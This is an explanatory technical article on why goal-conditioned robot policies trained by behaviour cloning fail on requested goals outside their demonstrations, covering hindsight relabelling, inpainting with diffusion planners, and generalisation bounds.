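# Why policies trained on demonstrations fail when asked for goals outside their data

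## Cloned policies, goals and the training distribution

A goal-conditioned policy takes an agent's current situation and a requested outcome and returns an action. In current practice, the policy is a neural network and the agent is usually a robot. A common way to build one is to record people operating the robot to perform tasks, then train the network to predict their actions. A user can then request many different outcomes from the same network without retraining it. This tends to work when the request resembles something in the recordings. When it doesn't, the robot may do the right thing, perform a familiar task that nobody asked for, or flail, and the training procedure alone does not determine which.

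### States, actions and the cloning objective

A *state* s describes the situation at one moment. For a robot arm, it includes the angles of the joints and the positions of the objects around it. (A real robot has only camera images and sensor readings, which are strictly called an *observation*, but "state" often covers both.) An *action* a is what the agent does next, such as a motor command. A *trajectory* is the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A *policy* π maps a state to an action or, more generally, to a probability distribution over actions, written π(a | s). A *demonstration* is a trajectory that someone produced while doing something worth copying, typically by controlling the robot remotely.

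Suppose a person has spent a few afternoons steering an arm so that it picks up cups and sets them down on the left half of a table. Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning on those recordings, D. It adjusts the network's parameters θ to

maximise E₍ₛ,ₐ₎∼D [ log π_θ(a | s) ],

which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible in the states where the operator took them. For a policy that outputs a single action, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, use the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action instead. The probabilistic form has an advantage, because people do the same job in different ways. If half the recordings carry the cup round the left of a kettle and half round the right, the action that minimises squared error is the average, straight into the kettle. A distribution can keep both routes.

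The goal-conditioned version adds the requested goal g as an input:

maximise E₍ₛ,ₐ,g₎∼D [ log π_θ(a | s, g) ].

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best solution is the frequency of each action in the data given that state and goal, p_D(a | s, g). For a pair (s, g) that never occurs in the data, this frequency is undefined because its denominator is zero. Two networks can therefore agree on every recorded example, get the same score, and still move the arm in opposite directions when someone asks for a cup on the right half of the table. Which way each network moves the arm depends on factors outside the recorded examples, such as the architecture, the optimiser, earlier training on other data, and the way the goal is encoded.

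### Hindsight relabelling

Recordings often come with only one goal each, or none. Hindsight relabelling adds more by treating what a recording actually achieved as a goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrated this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net. The shot misses, but the same movements would have scored had the net stood further right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot. They used relabelling in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from rewards. On a toy task of flipping a row of bits to match a target pattern, their learner managed rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Cloning applies the idea more directly. It uses no rewards and treats the recorded action as the correct answer for the relabelled goal.

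Take one short recording from the cup table, with four states and three actions. In s₀ the gripper is open above a cup. The operator closes it (a₀), which gives s₁, cup in the gripper. The operator carries the cup forward (a₁), giving s₂, cup held above a tray, then lowers it and lets go (a₂), giving s₃, cup on the tray. Relabelling pairs each action with every state that came after it:

| State | Action | Goal |
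|---|---|---|
| s₀, gripper open above cup | a₀, close gripper | s₁, cup in gripper |
| s₀, gripper open above cup | a₀, close gripper | s₂, cup above tray |
| s₀, gripper open above cup | a₀, close gripper | s₃, cup on tray |
| s₁, cup in gripper | a₁, carry forward | s₂, cup above tray |
| s₁, cup in gripper | a₁, carry forward | s₃, cup on tray |
| s₂, cup above tray | a₂, lower and let go | s₃, cup on tray |

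The operator was aiming only for the tray, which is the goal in three of the six triples. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) give the general rule in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. The action at time t is paired with the state h steps later, for every t and h the recording allows, and the policy receives h as an extra input. A recording of T states yields T(T − 1)/2 examples, so 500 states give 124,750.

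Methods differ in which later states they use as goals. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) cuts recordings into short windows and uses the last frame of each window as the goal. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) describes drawing goal frames uniformly from between 15 steps ahead and the end of the recording. The choice matters because a policy trained only on goals about a second away has no examples for a goal a minute away.

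Relabelling also needs some notion of what makes an action good. Ding and colleagues assume that each demonstration takes the fastest route between any two of its states. If the operator took a detour past the sugar bowl on the way to the tray, a policy trained on the relabelled data learns the detour too. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this assumption by scoring a policy only on whether it is at the goal when time runs out, so a slow route counts as much as a fast one.

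Every relabelled goal is one that the robot actually reached, and Lynch and colleagues build their method on this guarantee. The training set therefore contains no example of a request that the robot cannot meet, and so no example of how to respond to one.

### What can serve as a goal

A goal can specify only part of a state. Andrychowicz and colleagues had earlier defined a goal as a condition that a state either meets or fails, such as "the box is within a small distance of this point", regardless of what the arm is doing. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) lets the user mark which coordinates of the target state count. Across simulated manipulation tasks and five learning methods, including goal-conditioned cloning, average success was 55.0% with these goals and 24.5% with goals that specified every coordinate, including gripper positions and joint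 velocities irrelevant to the task. The way a goal is written also affects whether it is new. If a cup is on the tray but the arm is in an odd posture, the full state is unfamiliar even though the cup's position is familiar.

The goal can also be an image, as in the work of Lynch and colleagues, who give the policy a picture of the scene as the user wants it. Current robot models usually take written instructions instead. Human annotators generally write these labels for the demonstrations, because camera recordings don't come with descriptions.

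The goal can also be a number, such as a desired *return*, which is the total reward a trajectory collects. It can also be a limit on penalties. If each spill on the table adds a penalty point, a recording with two spills can serve as an example for "at most two". *Outcome-conditioned cloning* is a convenient name for all methods whose extra input is an outcome of the trajectory, whether a state, a return or a satisfied limit.

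*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence whose prompt can combine an instruction, pictures of the near future, the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for mistakes. The training data include failed attempts, labelled as such. At run time, the team asks for quality 5, no mistakes and a duration at the 15th percentile of the recorded lengths for that task, which is fast but well within the range of the recordings.

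### History and present use

Ghosh and colleagues trace relabelling to Kaelbling's work in 1993. Several groups combined it with cloning in 2019. Lynch and colleagues applied it to "play", long unscripted recordings in which an operator does whatever seems interesting. Ding and colleagues applied it to expert demonstrations. Ghosh and colleagues used no demonstrator. Their agent tries to reach goals, relabels its attempts with whatever it did reach, clones them and tries again. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the goal with the desired return and used the network design behind language models. Trained on fixed datasets of Atari games and simulated locomotion, the system was competitive with the leading methods that learn a value function (an estimate of how much reward is still to come).

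Robotics developers use the method heavily in 2026. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works, most of them on policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor actions. These policies control arms, wheeled and legged robots, drones and humanoids, and the larger ones learn from 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot recordings. The training objective for π0.7 approximates the formula above, the expected log-probability of the recorded actions given recent observations and the prompt. *LaST0.5* (2026) describes imitation learning on a mixture of data from remote-controlled robots, handheld grippers and first-person video. Some developers now add reinforcement learning, but according to Kadam and Parsa, fine-tuning on demonstrations from the target robot remains the default.

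### Support, and four kinds of unfamiliar request

The *support* of the training distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. The input to a goal-conditioned policy is a pair (s, g) of a state and a goal, so a pair can lie outside the support even if the state and the goal each appear in the data. With camera images, no pair recurs exactly, so researchers call an input out of distribution when the data contain nothing close to it. Researchers have to judge what counts as close.

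*Distribution shift* is the broader term for any difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. It can be mild, as when the same requests arrive in different proportions, or the inputs can fall entirely outside the support of the training distribution. It affects plain cloning even without goals. A small error takes the arm to a state the operator never visited, the next error is larger, and, as Ding and colleagues note, the policy can end up arbitrarily far from the demonstrations. When the policy also takes a goal, the user can make even the first input unfamiliar by choosing a goal outside the data.

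Broader data help, and play can provide them. Lynch and colleagues found that, for the same collection time, play covered 4.2 times as many regions of their simulated desk's interaction space as expert demonstrations of 18 tasks. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, if the data come from a behaviour with full support, a policy within ε of the ideal clone loses less than εT in its chance of reaching the goal over T steps. But the policy must be within ε for every state, goal and remaining time, and training lowers the error only on recorded inputs. If the data leave half of a table unused, they don't meet the theorem's conditions, however well the policy is trained.

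The cup table illustrates four ways a request can fall outside the data. In the recordings, cups that started beside the kettle always went to the tray, and cups that started by the window always went to a mat. The operator moved full cups slowly and sometimes moved empty ones fast, and worked only on the left half of the table.

When a policy is asked for a cup on the right half, the goal itself is new, because no recording ends there and no relabelled state lies there. Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) call this unseen-goal generalisation in *Bilinear Flow Policy*. The problem lasts for the whole movement, because every state along the way is paired with a goal it was never paired with in the training data.

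Suppose a policy is asked to move the cup from beside the kettle to the mat. Its training data includes that start and that destination many times, but never in the same recording. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) trace this gap to relabelling, which takes its goals from later in the same trajectory and therefore never pairs a state from one recording with a goal from another. If the two sets of recordings pass through the same point, the arm could follow one to that point and then switch to the other, which researchers call *stitching*.

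A user might ask the policy to move a full cup quickly without spilling. Each condition occurs somewhere in the data, but no recording meets all three. A prompt with separate fields for task, speed and quality makes such combinations easy to request. It is also unclear from the recordings whether anyone could do this, since the operator may have moved full cups slowly because they would spill at higher speeds.

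Whether a goal is possible depends on the robot's body as well as the goal. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that one arm may be unable to reach where another can. An arm that reaches one metre cannot reach a shelf two metres away, but a model trained on pooled recordings from many robots could have often seen longer arms reach such a shelf, and so treat the request as routine. The policy will output an action in any case, because its probabilities over actions sum to one whatever the input, and it cannot decline unless the designers have added a way to do so.

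A better method could achieve different results in each of these cases. The recordings already contain every piece of the route from kettle to mat, so the method has to join them. No rearrangement of left-half recordings contains a cup on the right half, so there the policy has to extend a pattern. For the distant shelf, the best the arm can do is stop.

Cloned policies do not always fail on goals outside their data. A network that has learned how reaching varies with the target's position on one half of a table may also reach correctly on the other, because the two halves are much alike. Andrychowicz and colleagues said their own method could learn to reach goals it had never observed. The measured results are mixed. Over seven simulated settings, Jung and colleagues found that a standard goal-conditioned policy succeeded on 30% of trials with goals outside the demonstrations, while their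 own policy, which works from the difference between the requested goal and a recorded example, succeeded on 79%. Lawson and colleagues kept the cloning objective, added generated goals to the training data, and raised average success on mazes that require stitching from 31% to 79%. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 did much better than its predecessors when asked to put the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what its recordings show.

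However, Kadam and Parsa review work in which models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Success on familiar goals is also a poor guide to success on unfamiliar ones. In the standard policy that Jung and colleagues tested, lower loss on held-out familiar examples did not consistently go with lower error on unfamiliar ones. Something other than fit to the demonstrations must therefore determine whether the arm reaches the right half of the table.

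## Inpainting: choosing an action by filling in a partly fixed trajectory

Bayes' rule splits the output of a perfectly fitted clone, the frequency of each action given the state and the goal, into parts that are easier to interpret. Let β(a | s) be the behaviour in the data: how often the demonstrators took action a in state s, whatever they were aiming for. The chance of seeing action a and then goal g factors in two ways:

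p(a, g | s) = β(a | s) p(g | s, a) = p(g | s) π(a | s, g).

Dividing by p(g | s) gives the perfect clone:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) p(g | s, a) / p(g | s).

The factor β(a | s) is how often the demonstrators took action a in state s, so it favours whatever they usually did there. The factor p(g | s, a) is how often they reached the goal g after taking a in s, which also depends on their later actions and on luck. The denominator p(g | s) is how often they reached g from s overall. It is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one.

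Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derived this decomposition to find out what outcome-conditioned cloning optimises. They assume that relabelling picks later states as goals, with weights that shrink by a constant factor per step of delay. Then p(g | s, a) is exactly a value function, the expected discounted reward for being at the goal if the demonstrators' usual behaviour continues after action a. The clone therefore weights each action by how often the demonstrators took it in that state, multiplied by its value, although nobody trained a value function. A method that maximised success would take the action with the highest value, regardless of how often the demonstrators took it.

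### A worked example with two actions

Suppose the agent can go left or right in some state. The demonstrators went left 80% of the time, and reached a certain goal after 10% of their left turns and 60% of their right turns.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Habit, β(a \| s) | 80% | 20% |
| Goal followed, p(g \| s, a) | 10% | 60% |
| Product of the two | 8% | 12% |
| Clone, after dividing by 20% | 40% | 60% |

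The demonstrators reached this goal 8% + 12% = 20% of the time. The clone reaches it 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60% = 40% of the time, which is twice as often. Always going right would reach it 60% of the time, but the clone still goes left in four cases out of ten because the demonstrators went left so often.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that three quantities are equal at every state for a perfect clone of successful behaviour. The first is the relative gain from switching to the clone's action choice, which in the example is (40% − 20%) / 20% = 1. The second is the chi-squared divergence Σ β (π/β − 1)², which measures how far the clone has moved from the data, here 0.8 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.2 × (3 − 1)² = 1. The third is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the success rates to their mean, (20% / 20%)² = 1. Russo calls this action-influence, and it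 measures how much the choice of action mattered in the data.

The equality means that a perfect clone departs from the demonstrators' behavior only as far as the variation in that behavior justifies. In Russo's example, the demonstrators choose equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The clone raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, a hundredth of the gain from always taking the better action.

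Cloning the clone's own attempts can help. In the left/right example, the new clone goes right 90% of the time and succeeds 55% of the time. Russo's result implies that no such round lowers the success rate when there is one goal and the fit is exact. This may not hold with several goals, because relabelling pools the actions that demonstrators took for all of them, and β becomes an average. Eysenbach and colleagues construct a case with two tasks in which this averaging leaves the clone about 13% worse than the policies that produced the data. They also prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse each time.

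### Zero divided by zero

Now ask for a goal g′ that never followed either action. Both values of p(g′ | s, a) are zero, and so is their weighted sum p(g′ | s):

π(left | s, g′) = 0.8 × 0 / 0 and π(right | s, g′) = 0.2 × 0 / 0.

No recorded triple contains both s and g′, so neither expression has a value and no training example penalises any answer. A larger network or more recordings of the same kind would not change this.

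Russo sets this case aside by assuming that the demonstrators could have succeeded from every state, however rarely. This limits the theory's reassuring result to goals the data cover. For such a goal, a perfect clone takes only actions the demonstrators took in that state, since β(a | s) = 0 for all others, and it does at least as well as they did. For g′, the formula does not rule out actions that no demonstrator ever took, and these are as consistent with the data as any others.

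One occurrence of a goal helps only a little. The frequencies are then defined, but they put all the probability on whatever the operator happened to do that time.

The goal g′ may also be reachable despite the zeros, which depend on what the demonstrators did after turning left or right. Someone who turned right and then did something new might have reached it. Training on nearby goals also changes a real network's output for g′, because the network uses the same parameters for every goal. Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether that change is in the right direction.

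### From missing pixels to missing actions

*Inpainting* originally meant repairing the damaged parts of a picture. A generative image model does it by keeping the intact pixels and sampling the rest. *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (Janati, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) treats the task as an inverse problem, in which a mask has deleted some entries of an unknown signal. Many originals are compatible with the remaining entries, so the solution is a probability distribution over originals. This distribution combines the visible entries with a prior learned from complete examples.

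Inpainting can also be applied to a recorded trajectory. The current state and the goal are known, like the intact pixels of a picture, and the model fills in everything between them, including the next action. *Uni[MASK]* (Carroll, Paradise and colleagues, 2022) shows that many familiar tasks fit this scheme. In each one, a model sees part of a sequence of states, actions and returns and predicts another part.

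| Task | Visible entries | Entry to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | States so far, earlier actions | Next action |
| Goal reaching | The same, plus the final state | Next action |
| Return conditioning | The same as for cloning, plus the return | Next action |
| Forward dynamics | Present state and action | Next state |
| Backward inference | A final state | The states and actions before it |

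The network is a version of BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. For each stretch of trajectory, the training program picks a masking probability between 0 and 1 and hides each state and action with that probability. It hides the return half the time. The main test was a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent fetches a key and passes through a locked door. A ten-step sequence has 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ × 2 possible masks, about two million, so the model had rarely, if ever, seen the exact mask for a given task during training. Even so, on half of the tasks it predicted held-out data better than models trained for that task alone. After fine-tuning on each task, it outperformed them on every task except plain cloning.

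Random masking can therefore teach a model to handle new patterns of hidden and visible entries, but it doesn't supply new values for the visible entries. If a user specifies a final state that no trajectory reached, or a return and a final state that never occurred together, the 0/0 problem recurs.

### One pass through the denoising loop

A masked model of this kind predicts each blank separately. If half the recordings pass left of the kettle and half pass right, the model can correctly give each side 50% at every step in the middle of the route, but sampling each step independently could put the cup on the left at one step and on the right at the next. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by predicting one action at a time and taking the next state from the environment.

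Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, sample the whole trajectory together. Their planner, Diffuser, stores a trajectory as an array with one column per time step, the state on top and the action below:

τ = [ s₀ s₁ … s_T ; a₀ a₁ … a_T ].

The trajectory model is a *diffusion model*, which generates data by removing noise in many small steps. Training mixes a recorded array τ⁰ with random noise ε to get τⁱ = √αᵢ τ⁰ + √(1 − αᵢ) ε, and adjusts the network to predict ε from τⁱ. The number αᵢ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level i rises.

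Suppose the cup is by the window and the user wants it on the mat. Planning then goes as follows:

1. The program fills an array with pure noise. It writes the present state into the first column and the goal into the state entry of the last column.
2. The network estimates the noise in the array. Removing a little of it gives the mean μ of a slightly cleaner array.
3. The program samples that cleaner array from a normal distribution around μ.
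4. Step 3 has also altered the first and last columns, so the program overwrites them with the exact start and goal.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 at the next lower noise level until no noise is left.
6. The robot carries out the first action and the program plans afresh, or the robot follows the whole plan.

At each step, the network adjusts every column of the plan using only nearby columns. The fixed ends first affect their neighbours, then their neighbours' neighbours, and over many steps the middle of the plan comes to fit both ends. These local adjustments also let Diffuser produce routes that were not in its training data. Janner and colleagues trained one copy only on straight paths, and it produced V-shaped paths by joining two straight pieces where they crossed.

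Step 4 has variants. *RePaint*, an image method that *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) applies to dead regions of a particle detector, first adds noise to the known values y so that they match the current noise level. With a mask M that is 1 at known entries and 0 elsewhere, the new array is

x′ = M ⊙ (√ᾱ y + √(1 − ᾱ) ε) + (1 − M) ⊙ x_denoised,

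where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ᾱ sets the noise level. The program then adds noise to the whole array again and repeats the step several times, so that the filled-in region blends with its surroundings. *Stochastic interpolants with data-dependent couplings* (2023) lists examples of both habits, pasting in clean values and pasting in noised ones.

Pasting only approximates Bayes' rule. Each step samples the blanks given a noised copy of the known entries, whereas the true conditional distribution also uses their clean values. *Diffusion probabilistic modeling of protein backbones in 3D for the motif-scaffolding problem* (2022) contains a proof that the resulting error comes from the noising process, so a more expressive network can't remove it. The sampler in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023) corrects the error by maintaining and reweighting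 many candidate fillings, and it approaches the exact conditional distribution as the number of candidates grows. A diffusion planner that relies on pasting can therefore depart from the ideal clone even when the goal is well represented in the demonstrations.

The approximation was good enough for some strong results. In the largest of three simulated mazes, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100, Diffuser scored 123 and the best competing method that learned a value function scored 59. With a new random goal in each episode, the scores were 132 and 14. These goals weren't far from the data, though, because the recordings showed a controller travelling between random points of the same maze. Stacking blocks was harder. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations, then used gradients to steer the sampling towards towers in a specified order or new arrangements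 of blocks. Diffuser scored 46 out of 100 on the ordered towers and 59 on the new arrangements, and both competing methods scored zero on each task.

### Filling in the goal as well

A person who says "bring me the mug" hasn't specified a final state, and the robot may not be able to see the mug. In *Planning as In-Painting*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) therefore have the network fill in the goal along with the plan, instead of fixing the goal in advance. Their array is a stack of maps of the scene. Some layers hold the agent's current observations, one layer per future step holds a predicted position, and an extra layer holds an estimate of the goal's location. The observed layers stay fixed, while the plan and goal layers start as noise and the network denoises them together, with the instruction as a further input. Because the network also receives clean observations during training,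 the observed values don't have to be pasted in during denoising.

The plan contains no actions, so a separate program works out how to get from each predicted state to the next, for instance by path search on a grid or by calculating joint angles for an arm. The agent takes one step, observes again and redraws the rest of the plan. Yang and colleagues introduced the goal layer and the constant replanning because planners of this type tend to hallucinate the parts of a scene they can't see.

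*GenPlan* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) applies a similar idea to discrete entries. Its network learns to restore masked goals, states and actions jointly. Karthikeyan and Pant trained it on demonstrations of reaching a single goal and tested it on missions with several goals, walls and locked doors, where it beat earlier methods by more than 10%. The diffusion and energy-based planners they compared it with often got stuck on cases outside the training data.

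### Where the analogy is exact

For a model of whole trajectories, inpainting is a literal description. Such a model assigns a probability p(s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T) to every complete sequence. Fixing the two ends and summing over everything in between except the first action gives

p(a₀ | s₀, s_T = g) = Σ p(s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T = g) / p(s₀, s_T = g).

If "reaching g" means being at g at step T, a perfect trajectory model with an exact sampler chooses the first action with the same probabilities as a perfect clone of the same data.

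Most goal-conditioned policies, however, output only the next action or a short run of actions, so training never requires the network to represent the states on the way to the goal. Calling its output a filled-in blank is an interpretation. It accurately describes the probabilities an ideal network would give, and it correctly predicts both the pull toward habitual actions and the 0/0 gap for goals absent from the data. It doesn't describe how the network computes its output, or imply that the network contains a hidden plan ending at the goal.

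An engineer can check a complete plan for collisions and reject it before the robot moves, but a policy that outputs one action provides no such plan to check. The two approaches also agree only on the support of the data. For a start and goal that no recording connects, Diffuser's step-by-step smoothing may join two pieces of recorded trajectories, while an action-only network trained on the same recordings may do something entirely different.

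### Smooth plans that cannot be executed

Diffuser is meant to sample trajectories in proportion to p(τ) h(τ), where p is the learned model and h is zero for every trajectory that lacks the fixed entries. If the user fixes an entry to a value that p rules out, the product is zero everywhere, leaving no distribution to sample. But the loop never calculates the product's total, so it still runs its usual number of steps and returns an array with the requested goal in the last column, because step 4 put it there.

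The arm has a reach of one metre, and the shelf is two metres away. The last column is fixed with the gripper at the shelf. The network was trained on recordings in which the gripper moves a few centimetres per step along a smooth curve, so it fills the earlier columns with small, smooth steps leading to the shelf. Any two neighbouring columns may look like ordinary motion, but somewhere past the halfway point the plan puts the gripper further from the base than the arm can reach.

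Walls cause a similar problem. The recordings contain no states inside a wall, but they also contain no states in a free corner that nobody happened to visit, and nothing in the data marks the difference. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, collected plans in which Diffuser, given a start and a goal in the large maze, drew a path straight through walls. To detect such plans automatically, they add noise to a finished plan, let the model clean it up again, and measure how far the result is from the original:

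restoration gap(τ) = E ‖ τ − restore(perturb(τ)) ‖.

Plans through walls had larger gaps than normal ones, and steering the sampling towards smaller gaps improved poor plans. But the test measures distance from what the model has learned, so it could presumably also flag an executable plan for the unused half of the cup table.

Steering can itself push plans away from the training data. Many planners use a second network to predict a plan's return, and they adjust the plan at each denoising step to raise that prediction. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, show that the usual way of training this network produces the wrong adjustment. The network learns E[J], the average return J of the clean plans that could have produced a noisy one, while correct sampling needs log E[exp J]. In the worst case, the error in the adjustment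 grows at least with the square root of the number of entries in the plan, so long plans involving many joints are the most vulnerable. Their method finds the recorded trajectories nearest to the current plan and projects the plan onto the directions in which those trajectories vary. This keeps plans close to the data, but it is less clear that this helps when the requested goal is far from the data.

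Researchers can easily measure the problem by adding new obstacles after training. In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) did this in a maze with two obstacle layouts and with a simulated robot arm, over 100 runs each. The table gives the share of runs that broke no constraint.

| Planner | Maze, "broad" | Maze, "narrow" | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser without obstacle information | 0% | 0% | 6% |
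| Nudging by gradients | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| Moving the plan into the allowed region at every step | 22% | 78% | 77% |
| DiRecT | 97% | 94% | 100% |

Plain Diffuser had no input describing the obstacles, so its row shows how it performs without information about the constraints. The arm still reached its target in 96% of runs, usually breaking a constraint on the way.

The middle rows are more informative because those planners did receive the constraints. Giaretta and colleagues argue that forcing every noisy intermediate array to obey the constraints is a mistake, because only the finished plan has to. In the narrow maze, this forcing made 78% of runs safe but cut the task score to about a tenth of plain Diffuser's. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) illustrates how that can happen. Early noise places a plan in a region the demonstrations never used,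 and the correction then keeps it there, even though a valid route exists through regions they did use.

DiRecT predicts the finished plan at each noise level, finds a nearby plan that satisfies the constraints, and shifts the noisy array by the difference. This search happens at the time of the request and slows planning. In the broad maze, one plan took about 18 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for plain Diffuser. The difference was smaller on the arm, where DiRecT took 0.7 seconds and Diffuser took 0.2.

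A plan that satisfies every constraint can still fail when the robot follows it, because the states in the plan are the model's predictions and the real ball or arm may not move as predicted. Giaretta and colleagues therefore add a further constraint, a simple model of the dynamics fitted to the training data. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes the same weakness in planners that generate many candidate plans and execute the one with the highest predicted value. That value measures how desirable a plan is in the long run, so the chosen plan may begin with a step the robot cannot make from its current state.

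*P3* (October 2026), a planner that also accepts new constraints without retraining, assigns each constraint a number that is zero if the plan satisfies it and positive if it doesn't. The planner computes these numbers from its predicted positions and velocities, executes one action, and replans from the new observation. Replanning limits how far a wrong prediction can carry the robot, but it doesn't make an impossible goal possible. DiRecT's guarantee likewise assumes that some plan satisfies the constraints. If the constraints include the length of the arm, a solver looking for a route to the distant shelf can at least report that it found none, whereas the plain denoising loop always returns a plan.

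## Goals beyond the range of the demonstrations

For goals outside the range of the demonstrations, a policy's actions depend on the network's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it learn one rule rather than another when many rules fit the data equally well.

Consider an agent on a number line that can step +1 or −1. Every demonstration starts at 0 and steps +1 until it reaches its goal, a whole number from 1 to 10. Relabelling adds pairs such as "at 3, going to 7", but the recorded action is still always +1. At least three rules fit these data perfectly up to the moment of arrival:

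| Rule | Asked for 20 | Asked for −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | Heads the right way, never stops | Walks away from the goal |
| Step towards the goal | Reaches 20 | Reaches −5 |
| Copy the nearest demonstration | Correct as far as 10, where the recording ends | Copies the walk to 1 |

All three rules give the same first ten steps when the goal is 20, so someone who tested only that goal and watched only those steps would conclude that they all generalise. When the goal is −5, the rules differ from the first step, and only "step towards the goal" is correct.

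More recordings of the same kind don't help much. If the data also show the agent stopping on arrival, they rule out "always +1", but "stop at the goal, otherwise +1" still fits and moves the agent away from −5. A single demonstration of a walk to −1 would rule out that policy too. The input format also affects which goals are new to the network. If the input is the goal minus the agent's position, a walk from 12 to 20 starts with +8, which also occurs in walks to 8, but a walk from 0 to −5 starts with −5, which is still new.

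Real networks that perform similarly on familiar goals can also perform differently on unfamiliar ones. In simulation, Jung and colleagues compared a standard goal-conditioned policy built on a simple feed-forward network with one built on a Transformer. The trained policies succeeded on 94–99% of familiar goals. On goals outside the demonstrations, the feed-forward policy succeeded 30% of the time and the Transformer policy 20%.

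An engineer who knows the right rule can build it into the policy. One policy in the same study shifts or rotates its actions with the scene. Given exact object positions in a cube-pushing task, it reached every new goal, while the standard policy reached 31%. On a task that required relocating a ball using camera images, it reached only 26%, and a different choice of symmetry lowered that to 6%. Success on familiar goals did not reliably show which symmetry worked better on new ones.

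### Training goals on half a circle

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a two-dimensional version of the line problem. A point moves across a plane by at most one unit per coordinate at each step. The training goals lie mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lie all around that circle and a second one of radius 20. The ideal policy is to move straight towards the goal, so a network that learned this rule could reach any of the test goals.

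The table gives success rates at radius 10 and then at radius 20, for three training sets.

| Method | 10 clean expert trajectories | 10 noisy trajectories | 50 noisy trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 67% / 45% | 29% / 6% | 57% / 10% |
| Cloning with relabelled goals | 72% / 3% | 66% / 12% | 98% / 33% |
| Weighted cloning | 82% / 40% | 94% / 53% | 96% / 81% |
| Pessimistic offline RL | 39% / 1% | 52% / 16% | 84% / 75% |

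If the test goals are evenly spread, about half of the radius-10 goals are within the range of the demonstrations, so a score near 50% there may involve no generalisation. The radius-20 goals are a harder test. Plain cloning reached 45% of them after training on clean data, but almost none after training on noisy data, because it had copied the noise. Relabelling the clean data cut success at radius 20 to 3%. Relabelled goals lie on the recorded paths, so they add no examples of goals further out, but that doesn't explain such a large drop.

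Offline reinforcement learning (RL) trains a value function on a fixed dataset. The method here is temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the estimate for the next state. The value function can badly overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data, and the agent gets no new experience to correct the error. Yang and colleagues saw this in a method with no safeguard against it. The agent avoided the recorded actions, followed odd paths and reached no goals after training on either set of ten trajectories.

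*Pessimistic* methods such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) lower the estimated value of actions that the data don't contain. On the clean data, this kept the agent's paths in the upper half of the plane. Success at radius 20 stayed below 10% at all five strengths of pessimism tested, from 0.01 to 5. The method did well only with 50 noisy trajectories, which covered more of the plane.

Weighted cloning did best overall of these four. It copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those a value function rates highly, so it can discount the noise without penalising unfamiliar actions at new goals.

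### A bound larger than any possible loss

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a policy π does than an expert on a new distribution of starts and goals. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × [ ε̂ + ε_E + d₁ + √((log 2|Π| + log 1/δ) / 2m) ].

R_max is the largest reward per step. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The bracket has four terms:

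- ε̂ is the imitation loss, the distance between the policy's actions and the behaviour it copies, measured on the training data.
- ε_E is the distance between that copied behaviour and a true expert's. It is large if the demonstrators were poor.
- d₁ is the distribution shift. Take the set of start–goal pairs whose probability differs most between training and test, and double the difference. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap.
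- The square root is the cost of having only m examples with which to choose among |Π| candidate policies.

Suppose training has gone perfectly and every term except d₁ is zero. If the new goals are entirely outside the data, d₁ = 2. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 2R_max / 0.01² = 20,000 R_max, so the bound is 40,000 R_max. But the largest possible discounted return is R_max / (1 − 0.99) = 100 R_max. The bound is 400 times the largest loss any policy could suffer, so it provides no useful guarantee for these goals.

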